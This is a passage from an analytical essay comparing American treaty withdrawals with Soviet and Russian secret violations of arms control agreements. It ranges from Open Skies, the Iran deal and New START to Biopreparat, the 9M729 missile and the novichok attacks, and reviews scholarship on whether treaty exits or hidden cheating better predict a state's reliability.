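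The complaints had some basis, but they were minor compared with the INF violation. The State Department had raised concerns about Russian compliance since 2005 and first declared a formal violation in 2018. Russia had limited flights over Kaliningrad to 500 kilometres, but in February 2020, three months before Pompeo's announcement, it allowed one of 505 kilometres. The United States had also limited Russian flights over Hawaii. Davis reports that no other member thought Russia's conduct endangered the treaty. Twelve European governments shared the American concerns but said they regretted the decision and would stay in the treaty. Many of them have few or no spy satellites, so they had more to lose than the United States.

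The American withdrawal from the Treaty on Open Skies was valid towards the other members but quite possibly illegal under American law. In 2019 Congress had required the administration to notify it at least 120 days before giving notice to the other members. The administration did not do so, on the view that Congress cannot restrict a president in this way, according to *United States Gives Notice of Withdrawal from Treaty on Open Skies* (2020). Waiting would have delayed the exit to about March 2021, two months into the next presidential term.

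As a candidate, Joe Biden condemned the withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty, but he did not reverse it in office. His administration told Russia in May 2021 that the United States would not rejoin, and had already told allies that rejoining might "send the wrong message" while Russia kept violating the treaty, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Open Skies Treaty*. Rejoining would also have required a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Russia had demanded a binding promise that the remaining members would not share their images with the United States, and 16 European members rejected its deadline. The Arms Control Association's *Russia Puts Open Skies Withdrawal Process Into Motion* reports that in April 2021 Russia offered to reconsider its own departure if the United States returned. Russia left that December and blamed the United States, according to The Barents Observer's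 *Russia leaves Open Skies Treaty, but on-ground arms inspections continue* (2021).

### The Iran deal and the end of New START

Under the 2015 deal, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. The State Department described the deal as a set of political commitments rather than a treaty or an executive agreement, and it had no withdrawal clause. The UN Security Council endorsed the deal, and Iran later argued that the American exit violated the Council's resolution. American officials replied that the relevant passage only "calls upon" states to support the deal.

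International inspectors reported repeatedly that Iran was keeping to the nuclear deal, apart from twice holding slightly too much heavy water in 2016. The Trump administration also told Congress twice in 2017 that Iran was complying. Trump still withdrew in May 2018. His main objections were that the key limits would expire after 10 to 15 years and that the deal did not cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups. He also cited documents that Israel had taken from an Iranian archive as proof that Iran had lied about its earlier weapons work. These may be good reasons not to make such a deal, but they are poor evidence that Iran had broken it, and the terms Trump disliked had been in it since 2015.

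Iran stayed within the nuclear deal's limits for about a year after the United States withdrew, then began to exceed them step by step, announcing each step as a response to American sanctions. By June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites, Iran had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, not far below weapons grade. The link between withdrawal and consequences is easier to trace here than for any other American treaty exit, because inspectors were measuring Iran's stockpile before and after.

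New START, by contrast, expired on 5 February 2026 without either country withdrawing. The treaty allowed a single extension of up to five years, which Biden and Putin had used in 2021. In September 2025, Putin proposed that both sides keep to its central limits for another year. Trump at first said this sounded like a good idea, but on the day the treaty expired he called instead for "a new, improved, and modernized Treaty", according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026).

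Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's top arms control official, explained the refusal in Geneva the next day. He said that the treaty left out Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons, its new nuclear-powered cruise missile and torpedo, and China's entire arsenal. The Washington Times (2026) also reports that he argued the United States should not accept the limits while China was close to reaching the same numbers. This overstates how close China is, since its whole stockpile is well under half of New START's ceiling for deployed warheads. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated the treaty, told senators that a temporary deal would serve American interests, because without one the United States might face a rapid Russian expansion at the same time as the Chinese one. But Russian compliance would have been hard to verify. Inspections had stopped in 2020 and Russian data exchanges in 2023, so Washington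 would have had to rely on satellites and other intelligence.

When the United States turned down Putin's offer, it declined a new commitment rather than breaking an existing one, much as it had when it rejected the bioweapons protocol in 2001. The two governments' positions may have been similar in practice. Russia's foreign minister said that month that Russia would hold its forces steady if the United States did, and DiNanno said that American forces would grow only if the president ordered it.

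### Whether the exits fuelled new weapons programmes

*The U.S. Exit From the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* (Acton, 2021) argues that Bush's decision to leave the treaty did lasting harm. Russian and Chinese leaders fear that the United States could one day stop their missiles and so be free to coerce them, and they have built weapons to get around its defences. In 2018 Putin unveiled a long-range gliding weapon, along with the cruise missile and torpedo that DiNanno later complained about, and presented them as an answer to the end of the ABM Treaty. China has put several warheads on some of its missiles, and in 2021 it tested an orbital weapon that can release a glider. Acton thinks the United States got little in return. Its interceptors had hit their targets in 11 of 19 tests, none of which involved more than one incoming long-range missile.

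Acton also thinks that Bush could have defended the country against North Korea without leaving the treaty, because it allowed 100 interceptors in North Dakota and the United States has deployed only 44, in Alaska and California. This goes too far, because Article I banned a defence of the national territory wherever the interceptors stood, and Article V banned the development of ship-based systems like the one the US Navy used to shoot down a long-range target in 2020. Bush would have had to renegotiate the treaty or give up much of his plan.

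The START II law is the best evidence that the exit changed Russian behaviour. The Russian parliament passed it 20 months before Bush gave notice, so it cannot be an excuse made up afterwards, and Moscow acted on it within a day of the exit. But many Russian politicians had disliked START II from the beginning and may have been glad to lose it.

The glider may not have been a response to the American withdrawal. Acton notes that Russia first tested it in about 2004, two years after the withdrawal, but two years is a short time to develop such a weapon, and Soviet engineers had begun work on gliders in the 1980s, when President Reagan was planning a missile shield. That history suggests that American missile defence worries Moscow a great deal, with or without a treaty. Putin's statements do not settle the question, because he had reason to sound unconcerned in 2001, when he wanted good relations,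 and to blame Washington in 2018.

The link in timing between the American exit from the ABM Treaty and China's buildup is even weaker. Outside estimates put China's arsenal below 300 warheads until about 2019, 17 years after the exit. In 2020 an American general responsible for defending North America said that China wanted enough weapons to survive a first strike and still get through American defences, so the motive is plausible. But China had also become much richer and its relations with the United States much worse, so nobody can know what it would have built if the treaty had survived.

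The end of the INF Treaty may have added to the pressure on China to expand its nuclear force. Zhao warned in 2018 that Chinese strategists saw new American missiles in Asia as a threat to that small force, and that this could push Beijing into "radical measures" to enlarge it. The expansion was under way before the first Typhon launcher reached the Philippines in 2024, so the missiles' presence cannot have started it, though fear of them may have contributed. In Europe, Russia had the 9M729 missile years before the American exit, but the treaty's end also freed it to build more openly. Russia fired a new intermediate-range missile at Ukraine in 2024, and in 2025 it dropped its promise not to deploy such weapons first.

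Defenders of the withdrawals can point to forecasts that came true. In his notice of withdrawal from the ABM Treaty, Bush warned of hostile states with long-range missiles, and North Korea tested one in 2017. Bolton often mocked the journalists who had called the treaty the "cornerstone" of strategic stability, since stability did not collapse when the treaty ended. He was right for the first decade, and the United States and Russia concluded New START in 2010. But since February 2026 no treaty has limited American or Russian nuclear forces. Russia bears a good part of the blame, having violated one treaty and suspended another.

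Later presidents have not reversed any of these exits. Barack Obama did not try to restore the ABM Treaty, and Biden tried but failed to revive the Iran deal. A country that signs an agreement with the United States should therefore expect an American exit to be permanent. It might also consider that the United States stayed in the ABM and INF treaties for about 30 years each and in Open Skies for almost 19 after it took effect, but left the Iran deal, the only one of the four that was not a treaty, after less than three.

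## Soviet and Russian violations

A government that secretly breaks a treaty while staying in it still benefits from the other parties' restraint, and they may not discover the violation for years. The Soviet Union did this with biological weapons, and Russia later did it with a cruise missile and nerve agents. These cases are the main evidence for the common claim that great powers cheat on arms control.

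### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The BWC bans biological weapons and obliges its members to destroy their stocks. The Soviet Union signed it in 1972. Before it entered into force in 1975, the Soviet leadership decided to expand its weapons work and set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation, to hide much of it behind drug and vaccine research. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox.

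Outsiders got their first good clue from an accident in April 1979, when anthrax killed more than 60 people in Sverdlovsk, a city with a military microbiology plant. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected a leak from the plant, but Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long campaigned against biological weapons, still found the Soviet explanation plausible in 1988. He changed his mind after leading a team to the city in the early 1990s. In a 1994 paper in *Science*, he and his colleagues showed that most of the victims had been in a narrow zone downwind of the plant on the same day.

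Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in October 1989 and described the programme. The British and American governments then pressed Mikhail Gorbachev about it in private but said little publicly, partly because they did not want to weaken him. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, moved to the United States in 1992 and gave a fuller account. That April, President Yeltsin confirmed that the programme had existed, 17 years after the treaty took effect.

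Moscow faced few consequences for this violation. In September 1992 it agreed with Washington and London to allow visits to one another's facilities, but the arrangement collapsed within a few years, before any foreigner had seen inside Russia's military laboratories.

The Soviet motive is less clear than the violation. Many people in the programme believed that the United States was secretly continuing its own, although President Nixon had closed it in 1969. Raymond Garthoff, a historian and former American diplomat, argued in 2000 that American double agents had encouraged that belief by feeding Moscow false information. If he is right, the treaty's lack of inspections helped Moscow hide its programme and also left it unable to confirm that the American one had closed.

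### The 9M729 missile

The INF Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, but it let each side test a missile meant for ships or aircraft from a fixed launcher on land. Russia used this exception as cover, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the American intelligence agencies. Russia first flew the 9M729 well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then flew the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. Each test could have been legal on its own, so the United States had to establish that both involved the same missile.

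Russia began flight-testing the missile in 2008, but Washington did not raise the matter with Moscow until 2013 and did not publicly accuse it of violating the INF Treaty until July 2014. At the time, the Federation of American Scientists' *Russia Declared In Violation Of INF Treaty* suggested that the delay arose because intelligence analysts had disagreed about the missile's range, or because the early flights had stayed under the treaty's limit. The treaty's on-site inspections could not help because they had ended in 2001.

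Russian officials at first said they did not know which missile Washington meant. After the United States published the missile's designation in late 2017, they acknowledged it but insisted that it complied, and in January 2019 they gave its maximum range as 480 kilometres. By then Russia had deployed it. Washington told its allies in 2019 that Russia had four battalions of the missile, and the Arms Control Association's *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium* reports that Russia may since have added a fifth.

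When the treaty ended, outsiders had to take most of this on trust because, as *The Moratorium That Was None* points out, nobody could verify the American test data from public information. The war in Ukraine has since supplied better evidence. A Ukrainian official said Russia had fired the missile twice in 2022 and 23 times between August and late October 2025, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Russia uses missile in Ukraine that led Trump to quit nuclear treaty* (2025). Ukrainian prosecutors said one of the missiles flew more than 1,200 kilometres, Daily Sabah reported in February 2026. That month, two specialists examined images of debris for Reuters, which strongly indicated the same type of missile, according to Kohanets in *The Russian Missile That Killed the INF Treaty Found in Wreckage*.

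The American accusation was very probably correct. An engineer would struggle to turn a 480-kilometre missile into a 1,200-kilometre one without changing it a great deal. Fabian Hoffmann, a missile researcher, had estimated from the missile's design that it could fly at least 1,700 kilometres, according to The War Zone's *Russia’s Treaty-Busting Screwdriver Cruise Missile Used Against Ukraine* (2025). Some doubt remains because Ukraine is hardly a neutral witness and Russia could have extended the missile's range after 2019.

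### Russia's charges against the United States

Moscow answered the accusation with three of its own, all under the INF Treaty.

One Russian countercharge was that armed American drones violated the INF Treaty. The treaty defined a cruise missile as an unmanned, self-propelled vehicle that stays up by aerodynamic lift for most of its flight, and it covered those that deliver weapons. Read literally, this describes armed drones such as the Reaper. The United States answered that a drone, unlike a missile, takes off from a runway and comes back. The negotiators in 1987 clearly did not have such aircraft in mind. Russia was also developing long-range armed drones itself, so it does not seem to have taken its own reading very seriously.

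Russia also objected to the rockets that the United States fires as targets in missile defence tests, some of which fly as far as the banned missiles did. The treaty allowed both sides to launch rocket stages for research under certain conditions, and the United States said its targets met them. Russia reasonably worried that the practice could preserve the skills needed to build such missiles, but preserving those skills did not violate the treaty.

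The complaint about missile defence launchers was stronger. The American base at Deveselu in Romania uses the Mk 41, a launcher that also fires Tomahawk cruise missiles from warships, and the treaty banned ground launchers for such missiles. The United States said the Romanian version lacked the software and equipment to fire a Tomahawk. Steven Pifer, a former American arms control diplomat, gave little weight to the complaints about drones and targets but thought this one had some merit. Theodore Postol, a physicist at MIT, argued in 2019 that the United States appeared to have violated the treaty too. The Pentagon weakened the American case by using a Mk 41 on land for a missile test just after the treaty ended, though it said the launcher was set up differently from the ones in Romania.

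Even if Russia was right about the launchers, its own violation was more serious. The United States put a launcher that it might have been able to convert at a publicly known site in Romania, while Russia built, tested and deployed a banned missile and lied about its range. Still, inspectors could have settled the launcher question, and Washington was slow to offer anything that might have helped settle it.

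### Nerve agents in Salisbury and Tomsk

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention must declare and destroy any chemical weapons they have. In September 2017 the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the treaty's inspections, confirmed that Russia had destroyed all its declared stockpile, nearly 40,000 tonnes.

Less than six months later, in March 2018, somebody put a nerve agent on Sergei Skripal's front door in Salisbury, England. Skripal was a former Russian military intelligence officer who had spied for Britain. He and his daughter Yulia survived, but a local woman, Dawn Sturgess, died that July after her partner found a discarded perfume bottle containing the poison. British scientists identified the agent as a novichok, one of a family that Soviet chemists had developed in secret, and four laboratories working for the OPCW confirmed this. The OPCW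 did not say who had used it, but Britain charged three Russian military intelligence officers, and a British public inquiry concluded in 2025 that President Putin must have authorised the attack.

In August 2020 the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny collapsed on a flight from Tomsk. A German military laboratory found a novichok in his samples. French and Swedish laboratories confirmed the finding, as the OPCW's laboratories later did using samples its own team had taken. Journalists led by the investigative group Bellingcat used phone and travel records to identify a Russian security service team that had followed him for years. Russia denied both attacks and said its own doctors had found no poison in Navalny's body.

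The OPCW's members had added novichoks to the treaty's list of controlled chemicals after Salisbury, and Russia went along with it. The change took effect two months before the attack on Navalny, and the agent used on him was a novichok that was not on the new list. (This made no legal difference, since the convention bans the use of any poison as a weapon, listed or not.)

Western governments had some warning, because a Russian chemist, Vil Mirzayanov, revealed the novichok work in the early 1990s. Russia prosecuted him for it. The American compliance report of 1993 mentioned published claims about a new binary nerve agent, but the US government could not confirm them. Russia left the novichoks out of its declaration, and inspectors spent two decades at the sites it had declared. The convention lets any member demand an inspection almost anywhere, but no member had done so by the time of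 the Salisbury attack.

More than 20 countries expelled Russian diplomats after Salisbury, and the United States and the European Union imposed sanctions after each attack. In 2023 Russia failed to win re-election to the OPCW's executive council. These violations are much better confirmed than most arms control violations, because the poison was found in the victims' blood. The attacks are strong evidence that Russia kept a forbidden capability and was willing to use it, but weaker evidence that it kept a militarily useful stock, because the quantities were tiny and neither attack had any military purpose.

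### The suspension of New START

Russia's 2023 suspension of New START is harder to classify because Russia announced it openly and did not withdraw from the treaty. Russia could have lawfully withdrawn on three months' notice, but the treaty had no clause allowing suspension.

The United States and Russia paused New START inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and in August 2022 Russia refused to resume them. In January 2023 the State Department found Russia in noncompliance for refusing inspections and meetings of the treaty's commission. Russia's *Foreign Ministry statement regarding the Treaty on Measures for the Further Reduction* (2023) rejected the charge. Two weeks later Putin announced that Russia would suspend the treaty, and the suspension took effect on 28 February. Moscow blamed Washington for a radically changed security situation and demanded that any future talks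 include British and French weapons.

Moscow said it would keep to the numerical limits until the treaty expired and continue notifying the United States of missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement. The United States responded by withholding its own data and notifications and refusing Russian inspections, but it too kept to the limits. It called these steps lawful countermeasures that it would reverse if Russia complied.

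Russia may have broken its promise, but probably only by a small margin. In the last data exchange, in September 2022, it declared 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit, according to the Arms Control Association. A force that close to the limit could exceed it when a submarine returns from maintenance. The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) judged with high confidence that Russia had not gone far above the treaty's limits in 2024, but said that it may have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number for parts of the year. It also concluded that Russia's noncompliance did not threaten American national security.

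The judgement came from satellites and other intelligence, not from inspectors, as the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* notes. Satellite images can show how many silos and submarines there are, but not how many warheads sit on a missile. Under the treaty, American inspectors could check this on up to ten Russian missiles a year. Dodge (2025), in *Next Steps in Arms Control?*, complains that "implausibly confident" official statements only delay a tougher response to Russia. Her concern about the loss of inspections is reasonable, but a large hidden increase would have required work at many bases at once, which American intelligence would probably have noticed.

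Russia also complained that the United States had removed submarine launch tubes and bombers from the New START count by converting them in ways it could reverse. The United States replied that the conversions met the treaty's terms. In July 2025 Congress provided $62 million to begin reopening the submarine tubes after the treaty expired, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Russia was right that the tube conversions could be reversed, though this does not prove that the United States violated the treaty.

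Suspending a treaty can also be a slow way of leaving it. In 2007 Russia "suspended" the treaty limiting conventional forces in Europe, which the United States said it had no legal right to do. Russia never resumed participation and formally withdrew in November 2023. The United States then suspended the treaty too, arguing that Russia's withdrawal and the war in Ukraine had fundamentally changed the circumstances. It had rejected a similar argument from Russia over New START nine months earlier, though Russia had launched the invasion to which the United States was responding.

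New START has no successor in sight. In November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and adopted a declaration promising dialogue on nuclear risks. The next day Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said there were no grounds for formal talks, with or without China, according to Kommersant's *Рябков* (2026).

### Christopher Ford's review

*Russian Arms Control Compliance* (Ford, 2020) reviews the US government's findings on Moscow since the first US compliance report in 1984. Christopher Ford, who was the assistant secretary of state responsible for arms control compliance when he wrote it in June 2020, divides Russia's record since the Cold War into nine areas. He found that Russia had consistently complied in one area, long-range nuclear weapons. He called its record ambiguous on a deal to dispose of surplus plutonium and on missile exports, and problematic in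 the other six areas: the INF Treaty, chemical weapons, biological weapons, conventional forces, nuclear testing, and pledges from 1991 and 1992, which were not legally binding, to eliminate shorter-range nuclear weapons.

He concluded that Moscow complies better when its relations with Washington are better. Moscow cheated at the height of the Cold War, improved as tensions eased and went back to cheating under Putin. Russia is therefore least reliable, he wrote, "when effective arms control is most necessary", and future agreements need strong verification and enforcement.

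The Krasnoyarsk radar is the strongest evidence for his reading. The ABM Treaty allowed early-warning radars only on the edge of each country, facing outwards, and in 1983 American satellites found the Soviet Union building one deep in Siberia. The Soviet government called it a space-tracking station. The United States refused to conclude further nuclear agreements until the radar was gone. In 1989, as relations improved, Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze admitted that it was "a clear violation", and the Soviets began to dismantle it.

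Other cases fit Ford's explanation less well. The Soviet leadership expanded its biological weapons programme in the early 1970s, when relations were unusually good, and Russia kept to New START's inspections for years after it seized Crimea in 2014. How much each treaty allowed inspectors to see explains these two cases better than the state of relations does. This supports stronger verification, which Ford already wants. But if he is wrong about the cause, good relations are not a reason to accept weaker inspections.

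Ford also counts American findings, which vary in reliability. The 1984 report that correctly accused the Soviet Union of having a biological weapons programme also accused it of helping to spread toxins, known as "yellow rain", in Southeast Asia. Meselson and others found that the yellow spots were mostly bee droppings, and the charge has not regained credibility. Ford quotes it without mentioning this. He does acknowledge that American officials wrongly suspected for years that Soviet nuclear tests exceeded an agreed limit of 150 kilotons. Joint measurements with Soviet scientists from the late 1980s showed that the tests had stayed within the limit.

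### Findings that rest on American intelligence alone

Some of the most serious current charges have no outside confirmation. The U.S. State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025) finds that Russia still has an offensive biological weapons programme, which it inherited from the Soviet Union and never dismantled. The public evidence is mostly that Russia is renovating an old weapons laboratory at Sergiyev Posad, keeps its military sites closed and has made it a crime to disclose details of the Soviet programme. All of this could point to an offensive programme or to secretive defensive research. The American finding has also changed over time. In 2005 the United States said Russia had an offensive programme, in 2010 it saw no indication that current research violated the Biological Weapons Convention, and it now says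 again that Russia has an offensive programme.

The charge about nuclear testing is weaker. The United States says that since 1996 Russia has carried out tiny tests that produced a self-sustaining chain reaction, in breach of the zero-yield standard. Many experts doubted the charge when the United States made it publicly in 2019. *U.S. Makes Noncompliance Charges* (Kimball, 2020) reports that the State Department repeated it a year later but admitted that it did not know how many such tests, if any, Russia had conducted in 2019. Russia denies the charge, but the lack of a signal does not prove that it complied, because the monitoring network could miss an explosion that small.

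The United States also changed its assessment of whether Russia was keeping its pledges on shorter-range weapons. In 2020 it said that Russia was not keeping all of them, but two years later it found Russia in compliance, according to *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns* (Rosa Hernández and Quinn, 2022).

### Cheating where detection is hard

Even without the disputed charges, Moscow's record includes a huge germ weapons programme that its own president admitted, a banned missile, pieces of which Ukraine appears to have recovered, and two poisonings that OPCW laboratories confirmed. All three involved activities that inspectors were not allowed to see or did not know to look for. Russia complied for about a decade with New START, which gave the United States regular inspections. The pattern is fairly clear, and it would be foolish to sign an agreement with Moscow that relied on trust.

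The pattern has exceptions, since Moscow has also broken rules openly when it expected few consequences. The Krasnoyarsk radar was enormous and visible to satellites, and the countries whose Open Skies flights Russia restricted could see the restrictions themselves. And inspections may not be the only reason Moscow kept to the nuclear limits, because those limits also constrained American forces at a time when Russia could not afford an arms race.

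Turning this record into a rate of violations is much harder. People can count only the violations that came to light, and they rarely count the promises that Moscow seems to have kept without inspectors, such as its promise not to put nuclear weapons on the seabed. The cases are also not independent, since the novichoks and the germ weapons came out of the same Soviet system.

The Russian baseline shows that a major power can hide a large violation for years, but it is weak evidence of how likely others are to do so. The Soviet programme had tens of thousands of employees, yet 14 years passed before someone disclosed it, and he had to leave the country to do it. China's government has at least as much power to keep its scientists quiet, so a Chinese violation would not necessarily become public quickly. The Russian record does not show whether Beijing would want to commit one.

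## Whether open withdrawal or hidden violation says more about reliability

The United States has usually left arms control treaties openly, while Moscow has more often stayed in them and broken them in secret. Defenders of the American record say that leaving is much less serious. Critics answer that a partner ends up without a working agreement either way.

### Why leaving may be the lesser fault

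Defenders of lawful exit can argue that both sides consented to the ABM Treaty's withdrawal clause along with its limits, so a state that kept the limits until it gave notice and left had kept its promise. Helfer (2005), in *Exiting Treaties*, describes exit clauses as a lawful, public way to end an obligation, and complains that international relations scholars had mostly recognised only two choices, cooperating and defecting.

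Open withdrawal also gives other governments warning. The American notices gave them six months, while the Soviet Union gave no warning that it was breaking the BWC.

Notice of withdrawal gives partners time to bargain or prepare defences. If the treaty is two-sided, it stops binding them too, so they can also build the weapon themselves. A state that cheats gets the banned weapon while still benefiting from its partners' restraint.

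The last premise is that open withdrawal keeps treaty promises meaningful, because membership remains a fair sign of compliance when states that no longer want to comply leave. If they stay and cheat, membership is weak evidence of compliance, and honest members come under suspicion too. Helfer sees a kind of respect for the law in a state that announces its departure and accepts scrutiny when it could have cheated in secret.

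The argument is mostly sound, but a state can abuse the right to withdraw. North Korea broke its safeguards obligations under the NPT and then announced its withdrawal. Helfer notes that withdrawal does not legally excuse earlier violations, but this rule gave South Korea little reassurance.

The claim about adjustment is the weakest of the four. Six months is a short time to develop a missile. The state that leaves needs time to develop one too, so its partner is at a real disadvantage only if the leaver has prepared in advance. It often can, because many treaties allow research on weapons they ban states from deploying.

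Leaving can also weaken support for a treaty at home. Good Authority's *When Trump withdraws from global agreements, will the public follow?* reports that the share of Republicans who supported the Paris climate agreement was 9.3 points lower after President Trump withdrew from it in 2025 than before. That would make it harder for a later president to return. (Few voters have firm views about missile treaties, so the effect there may be different.)

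### The damage that leaving does

A state that lawfully leaves an agreement does not restore what its partner has already given up. Before the United States left the Iran deal, Iran had shipped most of its enriched uranium to Russia and filled the core of a reactor with concrete. Iran later enriched more uranium, but rebuilding its stockpile took years.

Critics of withdrawal add that a powerful state can end a treaty by leaving, while treaties often survive cheating. The ABM and INF treaties ended when the United States left, but the BWC outlived the Soviet programme and the Chemical Weapons Convention is still in force after Salisbury. The argument holds for treaties with two parties, which cannot continue with one, but much less for larger groups. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) found that withdrawals generally do not end international organisations. A founding member's departure can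 hasten an organisation's end, but organisations seemed more likely to survive when an economically powerful state left, often because they reformed or the state came back.

A treaty's survival is also a low standard. The BWC remained in force the whole time the Soviet Union was violating it, but it failed to stop the Soviet biological weapons programme, the largest of its kind.

The critics' stronger argument is that frequent exits make long commitments less valuable. If a state has a 5 percent chance of leaving in any given year, the chance that it is still a member is about 60 percent after ten years (0.95^10) and about 36 percent after 20. Such a state could still be a useful partner in an agreement that brings benefits every year, such as a data exchange, but it would be a poor partner in one that required the other side to destroy weapons at the start in return for decades of restraint.

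### How other states react to an exit

*Damaged Relations* (Schmidt 2023) provides the best evidence on how leaving a treaty harms a state, using the United Nations' register of treaties. If Canada left a fisheries treaty that Norway belongs to and Chile does not, Schmidt would count how many of Canada's other treaties Norway and Chile each joined in the years before and after. If Norway's number fell and Chile's did not, the exit probably contributed to the drop.

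Schmidt did this for 222 exits between 1945 and 2010, each the first from its treaty, and compared members with non-members that had similar trade, power and treaty habits. Over the seven years after an exit, the remaining members joined 7.9 percent fewer treaties with the leaver, relative to the non-members. For an average treaty with 25 members, that is about 29 fewer ratifications out of an expected 368. He repeated the analysis as if each exit had happened two years earlier and found no drop, which suggests that relations had not already been getting worse. The effect was larger when the leaver was a major power.

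The non-members did not change their behaviour. An exit is public, so if leaving gave a state a general reputation for unreliability, outsiders should have become warier too. Schmidt concludes that leaving damages relations with the states left behind but does little to the leaver's standing elsewhere. His example is France's withdrawal from a NATO agreement on allied forces in 1966. When President de Gaulle said that American troops must leave France, the US secretary of state asked him whether that included those buried in military cemeteries. Other NATO members joined fewer treaties with France for several years, but the Soviet ambassador in Paris said that Moscow would be happy to sign a non-aggression treaty.

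China belonged to none of the three arms control treaties that the United States has left since 2001. These results imply that the exits did more harm to American relations with Russia and Europe than to Beijing's willingness to make agreements with Washington. But the end of the INF Treaty directly affected China's security, and most non-members in Schmidt's data probably had much less at stake.

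Only nine of the 222 exits were from security treaties. Schmidt left out two-party treaties, so the ABM and INF exits are not in his data. The register also does not record secret violations, so the study cannot show whether a state loses more by leaving a treaty or by getting caught violating it.

Data on withdrawals from international organisations has a similar problem. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) counts 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022. It finds that leaving harms a state's reputation as a reliable partner, but that about half of the states that leave eventually return. It argues that states mostly leave to bargain for changes. The United States has left UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, and rejoined it twice, but it has never rejoined an arms control treaty.

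### Whether a bad reputation carries over

Downs and Jones (2002), in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law*, argue that a state's conduct under one treaty predicts its conduct under another only within limits, although people who cite arms control records usually assume that it does. The burden of keeping an agreement varies, and a state breaks the agreement when the burden exceeds what the agreement is worth to it. Other states should therefore trust it less only in agreements that are open to the same pressures and that it values no more than the one it broke. For example, when the United States was behind on its UN dues but paying its NATO bills, officials at each organisation cared only about the payments to their own.

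This is a theory with illustrations, and it does not distinguish withdrawal from violation, but it helps in interpreting the cases. The United States left the ABM Treaty because it wanted missile defences, so that withdrawal should worry its partners in any other agreement that restricts a technology it badly wants. The withdrawal is weak evidence of how the United States will treat the NPT, which it values highly. The Soviet Union broke the BWC when many in its programme believed that the other side was cheating and nobody could check. Those conditions could arise in an agreement on almost any subject.

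An experiment supports part of the theory. *Reputation and Compliance with International Human Rights Law* (2019) describes surveys of 1,098 Americans and 1,000 South Koreans in 2016. The Americans read that South Korea had either kept or broken a treaty on the treatment of prisoners of war, and were then asked whether it would keep a new treaty protecting historical artefacts in wartime. Reading about a violation lowered their confidence by 23.3 percentage points. Their confidence was 4.7 points higher when the new treaty concerned artefacts than when it again concerned prisoners. The study emphasises that distrust fades as the subject changes, but most of it seems to have carried over to a related subject. South Koreans expected a violation to hurt their country's reputation across more subjects than it did among Americans.

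The most prominent sceptic is the political scientist Jonathan Mercer, whose *Reputation and international politics* studied crises before the First World War and concluded that a country's reputation is not worth fighting for. He argued that people explain another state's behaviour by its character when they dislike the behaviour and by its circumstances when they like it, whether the state is an ally or an adversary. An adversary that backs down therefore rarely gets a reputation for weakness, and an ally that stands firm rarely gets one for resolve. Appel (2013), in *America’s Reputation Isn’t On The Line*, quotes his later comment that leaders did worry about their reputations but "their worries were often mistaken".

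Mercer was writing about resolve, meaning a state's willingness to risk war, and his findings may not apply to treaties, which at least state clearly what each side has promised. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (2015), in *Revisiting Reputation*, also replied that the sceptics' own evidence does not support their conclusion. But Mercer's point about bias fits arguments about China well. An American with this bias will attribute a Chinese violation to the nature of the Chinese government, but Chinese compliance to circumstances, such as a treaty that required China to give up little. A Chinese official may judge American conduct in the same way.

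A reputation may also belong to a leader more than to a country. Renshon, Dafoe and Huth argue in *Leader Influence and Reputation Formation in World Politics* that it attaches more to whoever has more influence over the decision. An American president, acting alone, can withdraw from a treaty, so foreign governments might blame the president and wait for the next one. That would be risky, because the next president will have the same power. Schmidt found that an exit had much the same effect whether or not the country that left changed leaders.

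### Cheating unseen and failing to stay

A government considering an agreement needs to forecast whether the other state will secretly break it and whether that state will still be a member in ten or twenty years. The two forecasts require different evidence, though people often merge them into one judgement of "reliability".

A state's past withdrawals from treaties mainly help predict whether it will stay in others. They are weak evidence about whether it will cheat in secret, and may even make cheating seem slightly less likely, because a state that can leave easily has less need to cheat. When the United States wanted defences that the ABM Treaty banned, it left the treaty and built them openly.

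A past secret violation is mainly evidence about whether a state will cheat again. It does not suggest that the state will leave, because membership helps hide the cheating and the state benefits from the other members' restraint. The Soviet Union secretly violated the BWC but never left it, so a forecaster who looked only at its length of membership would have wrongly judged it reliable.

The two risks overlap. Germany secretly trained pilots and tank crews in the Soviet Union in the 1920s, in breach of the Treaty of Versailles, then openly renounced the treaty's military limits in 1935, when it felt stronger. A state may cheat while it is too weak to risk leaving a treaty openly, then leave once it is stronger. Under Putin, Russia also secretly broke the INF Treaty and later openly suspended New START.

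Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find that declining states are more likely to leave organisations, and reason that rising states should wait because they will be able to bargain for better terms later. Since China's power has grown so much, this would make an early Chinese exit less likely, although Germany was also rising in the 1930s and did not wait.

Withdrawal and cheating also call for different precautions. Inspections make cheating harder but cannot keep a state in a treaty. A partner can prepare for withdrawal by asking for a longer notice period and by not giving up early anything it could not quickly recover. But a treaty that is very hard to leave may tempt a dissatisfied member to cheat instead.

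Counting past cases also favours states that violate agreements in secret. Governments announce their exits, but others may never discover a secret violation, and if they do, the state will probably contest it. Morse and Pratt (2019) describe how accused governments first deny a violation or call it an accident, then try to persuade others that it was minor or will not happen again. A state with three exits and no known violations may therefore look less reliable than one with no exits and an undiscovered violation.

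### Japan's navy and the Soviet germ weapons

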